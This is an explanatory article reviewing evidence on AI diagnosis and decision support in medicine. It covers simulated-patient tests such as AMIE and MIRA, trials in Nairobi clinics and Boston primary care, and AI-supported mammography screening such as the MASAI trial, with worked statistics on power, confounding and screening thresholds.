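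Google has since tested a later version of AMIE in chats where actors playing patients could send photographs of skin conditions, ECG tracings and medical documents, which the first study left out (Saab and colleagues, *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, 2026). AMIE's top three diagnoses included the right condition in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for 19 primary care physicians.

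Liévin and colleagues (2026) compared AMIE's treatment planning with that of 21 physicians in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, using 100 scenarios that each ran over three visits. Raters judged the first-visit plan appropriate in 95% of cases for AMIE and 72% for the physicians. By the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%, as the cardiologist Eric Topol reported in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*. Liévin and colleagues concluded only that AMIE's management reasoning was no worse than the physicians' overall, but AMIE scored clearly higher on treatment precision (95% to 67%) and on how well its plans matched official guidelines (100% to 86%).

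The precision score may partly reflect how much detail physicians wrote down. In one example from Topol, a physician wrote that the patient should have an antibiotic, while AMIE named amoxicillin, gave the dose and duration, and added a check for penicillin allergy. A doctor who writes "antibiotic" in a study may well prescribe the right dose in a clinic, where the prescribing software prompts for one. Topol also doubts that a perfect guideline score is entirely good, because many guidelines rest on expert opinion and few take account of what a particular patient wants or fears. Nature Asia (2026) reported that the researchers think AMIE needs more work before clinical use.

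### MIRA, an agent in a simulated hospital

AMIE could only talk, whereas a doctor in an emergency department also orders tests and treatment through the hospital's computer system. In June 2026 a group led by Jakob Kather in Dresden published results for MIRA, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a series of actions instead of producing a single answer. MIRA works inside a simulated electronic health record, where it takes a history, orders blood tests and scans, interprets them, writes prescriptions, plans surgery and decides whether to admit the patient. It has eleven tools and more than 85,000 possible actions, according to The Decoder's article *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

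*Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Ferber et al., 2026) tested MIRA on 574 past emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A second AI played each patient and could reveal only what was in that patient's record. The researchers also checked 933 cases for information leaking to MIRA before it asked, and found none.

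On the 311 cases that doctors also worked through, MIRA made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time and the doctors 78.1%. It identified every case of appendicitis, while the doctors identified 88%. All but one of the 468 drugs it prescribed (99.8%) suited the patient's condition and were safe given their allergies, kidney function and other medicines. It ordered more blood tests than the doctors but far fewer scans.

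MIRA's record on procedures was weaker. It requested the relevant one, such as removal of an inflamed appendix or gallbladder, 53.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the doctors. A surgeon would usually make that decision, but the ten doctors in the comparison group all came from internal medicine, radiology, or cancer and blood medicine. Topol noted that the 78.1% comes from only four of them, all board-certified, and that a second group, which included trainees, did worse. With only four doctors, one person's poor performance could shift the result.

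MIRA's result is striking mostly because AI had recently failed at the same kind of work. In *Evaluation and Mitigation of the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Decision-Making*, Hager and colleagues (2024) tested openly available models on 2,400 patients from the same database, all with one of four common abdominal conditions. The models diagnosed less accurately than doctors, ignored guidelines and misread laboratory results. Two years later, MIRA, with stronger models and better tools, outperformed doctors.

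MIRA's developers describe it more cautiously than its abilities might suggest. *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*, the announcement from Kather's center, EKFZ for Digital Health, describes MIRA as a "co-pilot" and the study as a retrospective simulation.

### Records from a Boston emergency department

A test can use real patients' notes instead of having an AI act the patient. *Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (Brodeur et al., 2026) used the records of 76 people already treated in Beth Israel Deaconess's emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and experienced physicians each gave a second opinion from the written record. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) explained that they did this at three points, from a nurse's first assessment to hospital admission.

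The model's lead over the physicians was largest at the first point, when the record held the least information. It named the right diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of cases, while the better of two physicians did so in 55.3%. By admission, the model had reached about 82% and the physicians between 70% and 79%.

But 76 patients is a small sample. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the odds ratio for a right answer at the first point is 1.65 in the AI's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 3.2. Because this interval includes 1, chance could account for the gap. An analysis that paired the two answers for each patient might give a narrower interval. The result is more convincing alongside the other tests.

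| Test | Doctors in the comparison | Doctors' score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBench, hard cases | Generalists with reference works | 36% | 83% |
| SDBench, emergency cases | Physicians | 47% | 80% |
| AMIE, right condition listed first | Primary care | 66% | 78% |
| AMIE with images, right condition in top three | Primary care | 68% | 80% |
| MIRA, emergency cases | Board-certified physicians | 78% | 88% |
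| Boston emergency records, first point | Experienced physicians | 55% | 67% |

The AI scored higher than the doctors in every row, by 10 to 12 points in four of the six. Microsoft and Google were testing their own systems, but the last two rows come from university groups, which found leads about as large as Google's. The doctors' scores vary far more, from 36% to 78%, depending on the cases, the format and what counts as a right answer, so a figure like "83% accurate" means little outside the test that produced it.

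These results also understate current AI, because peer review is slow and models change quickly. AMIE's first study used PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023. MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024. Topol called the models in the two studies he reviewed "already obsolete" on the day the studies appeared.

Results on the *New England Journal* cases give a rough idea of how fast AI diagnosis has improved. McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, gave a version of PaLM 2 the full facts of 302 cases and let it list ten possible diagnoses. The right one was on the list 59% of the time. Two model generations later, o3 had to request the facts piece by piece and commit to one diagnosis, and it was right in 79% of SDBench's 304 cases. Those cases come from the same series but include more recent ones. The cases and graders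 differed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but o3's task was plainly harder.

### What test cases leave out

Newer models will raise these scores, but some differences between test cases and patients have nothing to do with the model. Science News reported in *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that the computer scientist Deborah Raji and her colleagues have argued that the usual benchmarks cannot measure clinical ability. In their view, the tests miss much of the complexity of real cases and, because they draw on physicians' knowledge, poorly represent what nurses and other staff know. Science News also reported that very few evaluations had tested whether LLMs could write prescriptions or talk with patients. AMIE and MIRA have now done both in simulation.

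Whoever writes up a case knows how it ended and tends to include the facts that turned out to matter, which makes the case easier for an AI to diagnose. SDBench and MIRA reduce this advantage by making the AI ask for each fact, but the answers are still clearer than a real patient's might be. MIRA's simulated patient drew on the discharge summary, which a hospital doctor writes at the end of the stay, when the diagnosis is settled. A real patient might describe chest pain as indigestion. The Boston study came closest to avoiding this problem because it used notes from the first few minutes, which contain no hindsight, but a nurse or doctor had still chosen what to ask the patient.

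In a Harvard Medical School study, LLMs were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities beforehand, when the diagnosis was still uncertain, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Clinicians use this list to decide which dangerous causes to rule out. AMIE's lists were better than those of primary care physicians, so LLMs' lists may be weak only compared with their own final diagnoses, not with doctors' lists. According to the *Nature Medicine* comment, a model with near-perfect exam results can still do badly on SCT-Bench, a set of 750 questions on how a new and conflicting finding should change a doctor's opinion.

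The emergency cases in SDBench, MIRA and the Boston study all produced the same ordering, which makes the objection that test cases are unrepresentative much weaker. That was once the easiest criticism to make, because SDBench's journal cases were chosen for having baffled good doctors, and a family doctor might not see one in a year. But none of the emergency cases covers the coughs, rashes and sore backs of primary care, and MIRA's patients had only eight different diagnoses. MIRA's cases and the Boston study's also come from one hospital.

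Almost none of the patients in these tests were well. Microsoft acknowledged in 2025 that its hard cases included nobody healthy or with a harmless complaint, so it could not measure how often the system would find disease that wasn't there. MIRA's patients all had one of the eight diagnoses. A program that named a disease for every patient would lose no marks for doing so on either test. AMIE's study included ten scenarios in which the patient had no disease, too few to show whether AMIE or the doctors handled them better. No later study of this kind has properly filled the gap. This gap may be the most important one for replacing a family doctor, since much of that job is recognizing that a patient needs nothing.

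Nobody examined a patient during these tests. MIRA could request findings, but only from a physical examination that a doctor had already done. The "tender lower right abdomen" that points to appendicitis reaches the AI as text, after a person has pressed in the right place and judged the patient's reaction. The photographs and ECGs that Google used cover the parts of an examination that a camera or an electrode can capture. For the rest, the tests support only the claim that an AI can do the reasoning if somebody else examines the patient. That person would not always have to be a doctor, since a nurse could do much of the examination.

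The answers in these tests also had no effect on real patients. SDBench counts the price of tests but not the radiation, the delay or the patients who give up on care. AMIE was tested over three visits about two days apart, but its patients were actors. Another benchmark, NOHARM, tries to measure harm directly, using 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Specialists rated thousands of possible recommendations by how much each would help or harm the patient. The share of cases with potential for severe harm reached 22.2% for the worst of the 31 LLMs tested, and models with better exam scores were only somewhat safer. NOHARM evaluates only written recommendations, so it can't show how many harmful ones a patient or pharmacist would have caught.

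The test questions may also have been in a model's training data. In *Benchmark bickering*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski described a dispute over a 2026 comparison in which general-purpose LLMs beat specialist medical tools. OpenEvidence, which makes one of those tools, objected that the general models had already been trained on the benchmark questions. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem is real for old and popular exams. Microsoft guarded against it by holding out the 56 most recent journal cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. The AI did about as well on those as on the older cases, so memorization does not explain its lead on SDBench.

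In Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess, patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. The plan is to start with people in the emergency department's waiting room, some of whom will have nothing seriously wrong.

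## What happens when AI advises on real patients

A program that does well on test cases improves care only if several other things go right. Suppose it correctly suggests pneumonia for a patient with a cough. The patient benefits only if the clinician acts on the suggestion, the patient takes the antibiotic, and the infection would not have cleared up anyway. The program may never suggest pneumonia if nobody enters the fever. Researchers who study quality of care therefore separate *process*, what clinicians do, from *outcomes*, what happens to patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the *JAMA* article by Emanuel and his coauthors, Ranji cited medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement as a reason for caution about their prediction.

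### A randomized trial in Nairobi

The best evidence on outcomes comes from a trial at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and is not a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI adviser. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer could use what they learned from the AI with one patient when treating the next. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, most with a fever or an infection.

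The adviser, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the clinics' electronic record system. It checked what the officer typed and gave feedback automatically. A green signal meant it had found no problem, yellow meant a minor one, and red meant something in the record looked wrong or dangerous. Officers could copy its suggestions into their notes, change them or ignore them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as failures. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

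Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favor of AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so AI may have cut the odds of failure by nearly half or raised them slightly. The researchers concluded that AI did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

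The raw figures give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against the AI. The adjusted figure accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. Such differences can reverse a result when one group has a larger share of its patients in clinics where failure is common, as the table shows with invented numbers for two clinics.

| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
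| North | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| South | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both together | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the North clinic, where more treatments fail with or without AI.

The real trial was about as lopsided as this. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585, and the Kawangware clinic had 329 and 24. With only about six officers per clinic, chance could easily put most of a clinic's patients in one group. The reversal implies that more of the AI group's patients saw officers, or attended clinics, with high failure rates.

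The adjusted figure is the better guide because the raw one mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of the clinic. It is still weak evidence of a benefit. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the AI, but they are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average of all of them. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, a small share of the 9,347 patients but a substantial number compared with the 196 failures.

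### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The AI improved the records. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Some of that improvement may come from the AI's own writing, since officers could copy its text.

Prescribing hardly changed. Among patients with a fever whose prescriptions the researchers examined, officers handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with AI and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They gave malaria drugs without a positive test to 6 of 30 patients with AI and 7 of 29 without it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, compared with 4 cents to run the AI, but the researchers had not planned the spending analysis in advance.

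One explanation is that officers often didn't take the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in about 92%. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's choice to follow or disregard the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

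These figures suggest that officers could have benefited more from the AI than they did. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that doctors who overrule a very accurate AI are more likely to add errors than to catch them, a disputed claim discussed in "Whether a doctor should check the AI". But the reviewers worked from records, whereas the officer had met the patient and might have known, for instance, that the patient had already tried the suggested drug. The physicians also rated 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If the software had acted on all of its red alerts, it would have made some mistakes that officers avoided.

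An earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same clinics had more encouraging results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covered about 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI. Both this result and the trial's can be right, because many errors don't affect whether the patient recovers. For example, prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is a treatment error, but the patient recovers just as quickly.

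The title of the University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, describes a secondary result, the better notes, and leaves out the primary one. According to the same announcement, the findings may not carry over to richer countries, where standards of care are already high. Penda's standards were fairly high too, with regular audits and feedback for officers, so the AI may have had less to improve there than in an ordinary clinic. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same buildings and could have shared what they learned, which would make the groups more alike.

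### Why a benefit is so hard to detect

About 98% of patients in the trial did fine without AI. Even perfect AI advice could have helped only the other 2%, and some of those patients would not have improved with any treatment.

The size of trial needed depends on its *power*, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of patients in each group is roughly

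$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates without and with AI. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If AI halved failures from 2% to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients per group. If it cut them by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%, the numbers are

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0177)}{0.002^2} \approx 73{,}000$$

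The number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many patients, and slightly more in this case. Trials also need more patients when failures are rare. If 20% of treatments failed, detecting a fall to 18% would take only about 6,000 patients per group.

Clustering increases the number of patients needed. Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 officers. The Kenyan researchers multiplied their sample by 1.5 to allow for this, and the same adjustment would raise 73,000 patients per group to about 110,000. They had planned their trial to detect a halving of failures, a very large effect for any adviser. At their enrollment rate, a trial of 220,000 patients would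 take more than five years, and by then the AI would be several generations out of date.

In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or went into hospital, far too few to detect a difference. The researchers considered a larger trial, but two outside academics calculated that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The organizers decided not to extend the trial.

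If replacing the clinician with an autonomous system raised treatment failures from 2% to 2.2%, a trial would need about 81,000 patients per group to have a good chance of detecting the increase, even before allowing for clustering. Over a million visits, that increase would mean 2,000 more failed treatments.

### Grading decisions instead of outcomes

Because measuring outcomes takes so many patients, researchers often ask experts to grade the decisions instead. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, using 461 video visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in the United States. Before each visit, a K Health app asked the patient about 25 questions over around five minutes. The AI combined the answers with the patient's medical record and suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and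 referrals. It was a collection of smaller prediction models and written rules, not an LLM. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the decisions, with the AI's suggestions shown further down the screen.

The AI and the treating physician agreed on everything in 262 visits and disagreed on something in 199. Four experienced physicians graded all 199 of those visits and a random 85 of the others. Two of them reviewed each case for about 20 minutes, and a third joined if their grades were far apart. They rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful.

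The judges knew which recommendations came from the AI, and some were employees of K Health, which paid for the study. This is a serious weakness because a judge who expects the AI to be right can easily decide a borderline case in its favor. Nobody knows how often the treating physicians scrolled down to the AI's suggestions. If they did so often, the study compared the AI with doctors it had already helped.

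The sample also left out visits where the AI rated the chance that a patient needed the emergency department as neither high nor low. In those cases, the software suggested considering the emergency department and withheld the rest of its advice. This happened in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, about one in five. Withholding advice is sensible, but it means the 77.1% applies only to visits where the AI did not withhold advice, and only to five kinds of complaint on which it had already done well.

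The AI's advantage varied even among those complaints. Urinary symptoms accounted for about a fifth of the visits. In those visits, the reviewers preferred the AI's decision 40.8% of the time and the physician's 9.2% of the time, which supplied nearly two-thirds of the AI's net lead. A program that is much better than doctors at urinary infections and slightly better at coughs could still be very useful, but the overall average doesn't show that difference.

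Zeltzer and colleagues concluded that the AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while physicians were better at adapting to new information from the patient during the visit. The AI made its recommendations before the video call, so it could not use that information.

### People who ask a chatbot for advice

Software that deals with patients directly has to get the facts from them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scripted case, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and had to name conditions that might explain it and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama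 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a web search.

When the researchers gave the LLMs the full cases, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. These people were no better than the web-search group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

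Much of the loss happened at two steps. First, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the missing symptoms came up later in just 7 of those. Second, many people failed to pick out the right condition from the chatbot's suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

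The researchers also replaced the human participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the people did, and they did poorly on different cases. This is a reason to be careful with tests like MIRA's, in which an AI plays the patient, although MIRA ran the conversation itself instead of waiting for questions.

It isn't clear whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants, who were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone with a real headache has more reason to keep asking questions and can notice things the script leaves out. Bean and colleagues accept that their scripted cases left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. But stress can make people worse at explaining themselves, and real patients have no script listing the relevant facts in plain English.

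The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and current chatbots reason much better and may be more likely to ask questions. Better reasoning alone would not have fixed the main problem, since the models already had the knowledge, but asking the right questions would fix part of it.

Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *AI in primary care*, wrote that the results would relieve family doctors worried about their jobs, because chatbots are not yet ready to replace them. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the experiment compared a chatbot with a web search and had no group of patients who talked to a doctor. The chatbots were also general-purpose products that left the patient to lead the conversation, whereas in a clinic the doctor leads it.

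### AI that takes the history

AMIE, the Google system that did well in consultations with actors, is designed to lead the consultation. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, uses the list to choose its next question, and reads its summary back to the patient for correction before offering any diagnosis. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston. Google's parent company funded the study.

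Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. A physician watched each chat through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was at risk, became distressed or asked to end it. AMIE told patients what the problem might be, and the doctor who later saw them received the transcript and a summary. Two patients missed their appointments, leaving 98 for analysis.

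The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat. Three times they spoke to the patient to clarify or correct something, such as a past operation that AMIE had placed in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports a later count of up to six chats that supervisors corrected or added to. As in the first phase of Utah's renewal pilot, the sample is too small to establish safety, since even if none of 100 chats is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous chats could still be as high as about 3%.

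Eight weeks later, doctors reviewed each patient's chart to find the final diagnosis. AMIE had included it in its list in 90% of cases, ranked it among the first three in 75%, and ranked it first in 56%. Its top-three score was 15 percentage points lower than with actors, and its first-place score was 22 points lower, even though the actor study used a much older model. The comparison is rough because the patients and grading differed, but the drop suggests that real patients are harder to diagnose than actors.

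Even the 90% figure is uncertain. No test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, often because the patient got better, so AMIE's answers were compared with the doctor's own judgment. The doctor could have read AMIE's list before making that judgment. AMIE did somewhat worse on the 46 cases that a test had confirmed, though the researchers still considered its accuracy high.

Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. This comparison was more realistic than the text chats with actors because the doctors could talk to patients normally, examine them and read their records. The doctors also had AMIE's transcript,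 while AMIE had only the chat. AMIE's performance is impressive under those conditions, but the study can't show what the doctors would have done without AMIE.

The doctors found the transcripts helpful in 75% of the 44 visits where they had read one and returned a survey, and several compared AMIE's work to that of a third-year medical student. They said they could spend less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them and discussing treatment. In another randomized trial, an LLM that took patients' histories before they saw a specialist also made the consultations more efficient.

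Neither result shows that the clinic needed fewer doctors. A physician watched every AMIE chat from start to finish, which probably took more physician time than it saved. Other services check less closely. The French company Alan, for example, has a physician rate each reply from its health chatbot within 15 minutes. Any saving would come from lighter supervision, and a trial would have to show that it is safe.

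The patients in the Boston study were also easier to handle than typical patients. They needed a laptop or desktop computer and had English listed as their main language, and they were younger on average than the clinic's other urgent care patients. Staff had screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have recognized an emergency. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and visits for mental health problems, but two patients who met these criteria got through because they had booked for a different reason and brought up their real concern only during the chat.

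## AI that reads medical images

Interpreting scans suits automation better than almost any other part of diagnosis. The input is already a digital file, so nobody has to get it by questioning a patient. The question can be narrow, such as whether a breast X-ray shows signs of cancer. The correct answer also usually becomes known, because a biopsy shows whether a suspicious lump was cancer and a cancer registry shows which women were diagnosed with cancer after a clear result. Researchers can therefore collect hundreds of thousands of images with known answers.

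### Training a classifier and choosing a threshold

An X-ray file is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. An *image classifier* is a program that turns this grid into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means disease is more likely. Most are neural networks, which pass the numbers through many layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable values called weights.

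During training, the computer calculates a penalty for each image. If the network gives an image of cancer a score of $p$, the usual penalty is $-\ln(p)$, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.3. For a healthy image, the penalty is $-\ln(1-p)$. The computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers then test the network on images they kept out of training.

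The labels on the training images matter as much as the program's calculations. The Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical developed its mammography program, Transpara, with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, including more than 10,000 marked cancers that biopsies had confirmed. The marks also show where cancers were visible on earlier mammograms but radiologists had missed them, so the program could learn to detect cancers that radiologists overlook.

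To turn a score into a decision, someone must choose a *threshold*, the score above which the program flags an image. Suppose a program screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer, with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It finds 48 cancers and misses 12. It also flags 2% of the 9,940 women without breast cancer, or about 199. About one in five of the 247 flagged women has cancer.

A lower threshold would catch more cancers. If it raised sensitivity to 90% and cut specificity to 93%, the program would find 54 cancers and raise about 696 false alarms. To find the six extra cancers, nearly 500 more healthy women would get a worrying letter and another appointment. More training might improve this trade-off, but people would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found.

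### Computer-aided mammography in the United States

American radiologists used software to find breast cancer long before modern neural networks. The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious areas, and a radiologist decided whether to act on each mark. Fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms involved CAD in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

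Money had already gone into computer-aided detection (CAD) by the time evidence of its effects arrived. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes a study of 429,345 mammograms at 43 US centers, in which CAD led to 32% more women being called back for tests and 20% more having biopsies, with no clear gain in early detection. Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer the software marked.

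Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied CAD again after radiologists had used it for years. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. By then CAD cost more than $400 million a year. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was lower with CAD (83.3% against 89.6%), though Lehman and colleagues advised caution about that subgroup. One possible reason for the lower sensitivity is that radiologists tend to overlook a visible cancer when the software hasn't marked it (see "Whether a doctor should check the AI").

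The early studies behind CAD found that the software marked a large share of the cancers on selected mammograms, but they gave little evidence of what a busy radiologist would do with thousands of marks. CAD did poorly as an addition to one radiologist but passably as a substitute for a second. In England, where two people read each mammogram, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008) reported a randomized trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. The single reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and the two readers found 87.7%, though the single reader called back slightly more women.

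### The MASAI trial in Sweden

European screening programs usually have two radiologists read each mammogram because a single reader misses many cancers. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covered about 258,000 Danish mammograms, the first reader caught 63.7% of cancers and the two together caught 73.9%. The second reading is expensive, since well over 99% of the women screened do not have breast cancer.

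The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could decide which scans need it. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, described how the AI group worked:

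1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. One radiologist read each examination with a score of 1 to 9.
3. Two radiologists read each examination with a score of 10.
4. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist first looked at the images alone and then saw the software's marks on suspicious areas.
5. Radiologists had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

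Limiting the marks to the riskiest 30% of scans avoided the flood that had sunk CAD.

Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other, a 44% reduction that matched the interim result. Most of the reduction follows from the design. If nine scans in ten need one reading and the tenth needs two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the same scheme would not reduce the number of readings.

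Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 338 compared with 262 in the group without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*). The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*).

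That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared over the next two years. The groups were large and randomly assigned, so they should have had nearly the same number of cancers, and about 65 in the other group presumably went undetected for those two years. Many of those should be found at the next screening, when they may be harder to treat. Others might never have caused trouble, and for women with such cancers an early diagnosis means unnecessary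 surgery. The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and none of the extra *in situ* cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue) were of the lowest grade. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

Results from ordinary practice are similar. Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and Denmark's program found more cancers with fewer false alarms after it adopted AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Neither comparison was randomized. In November 2026, England began recruiting for a larger trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential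 but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the AI replaced only the second reader. A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to replacing both. Two radiologists and an AI program read the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference within the margin the researchers had set. Radiologists still discussed each flagged scan before calling anyone back, but with the AI reading alone, they would see only a few scans in every hundred. This makes ScreenTrustCAD the best evidence in breast screening that AI could replace radiologists.

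### Eye photographs that no doctor reads

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), the first AI system that could give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if untreated. Staff in a family doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software gives one of three results: a referral to an eye specialist, advice to be screened again in 12 months, or a notice that the photographs are not good enough.

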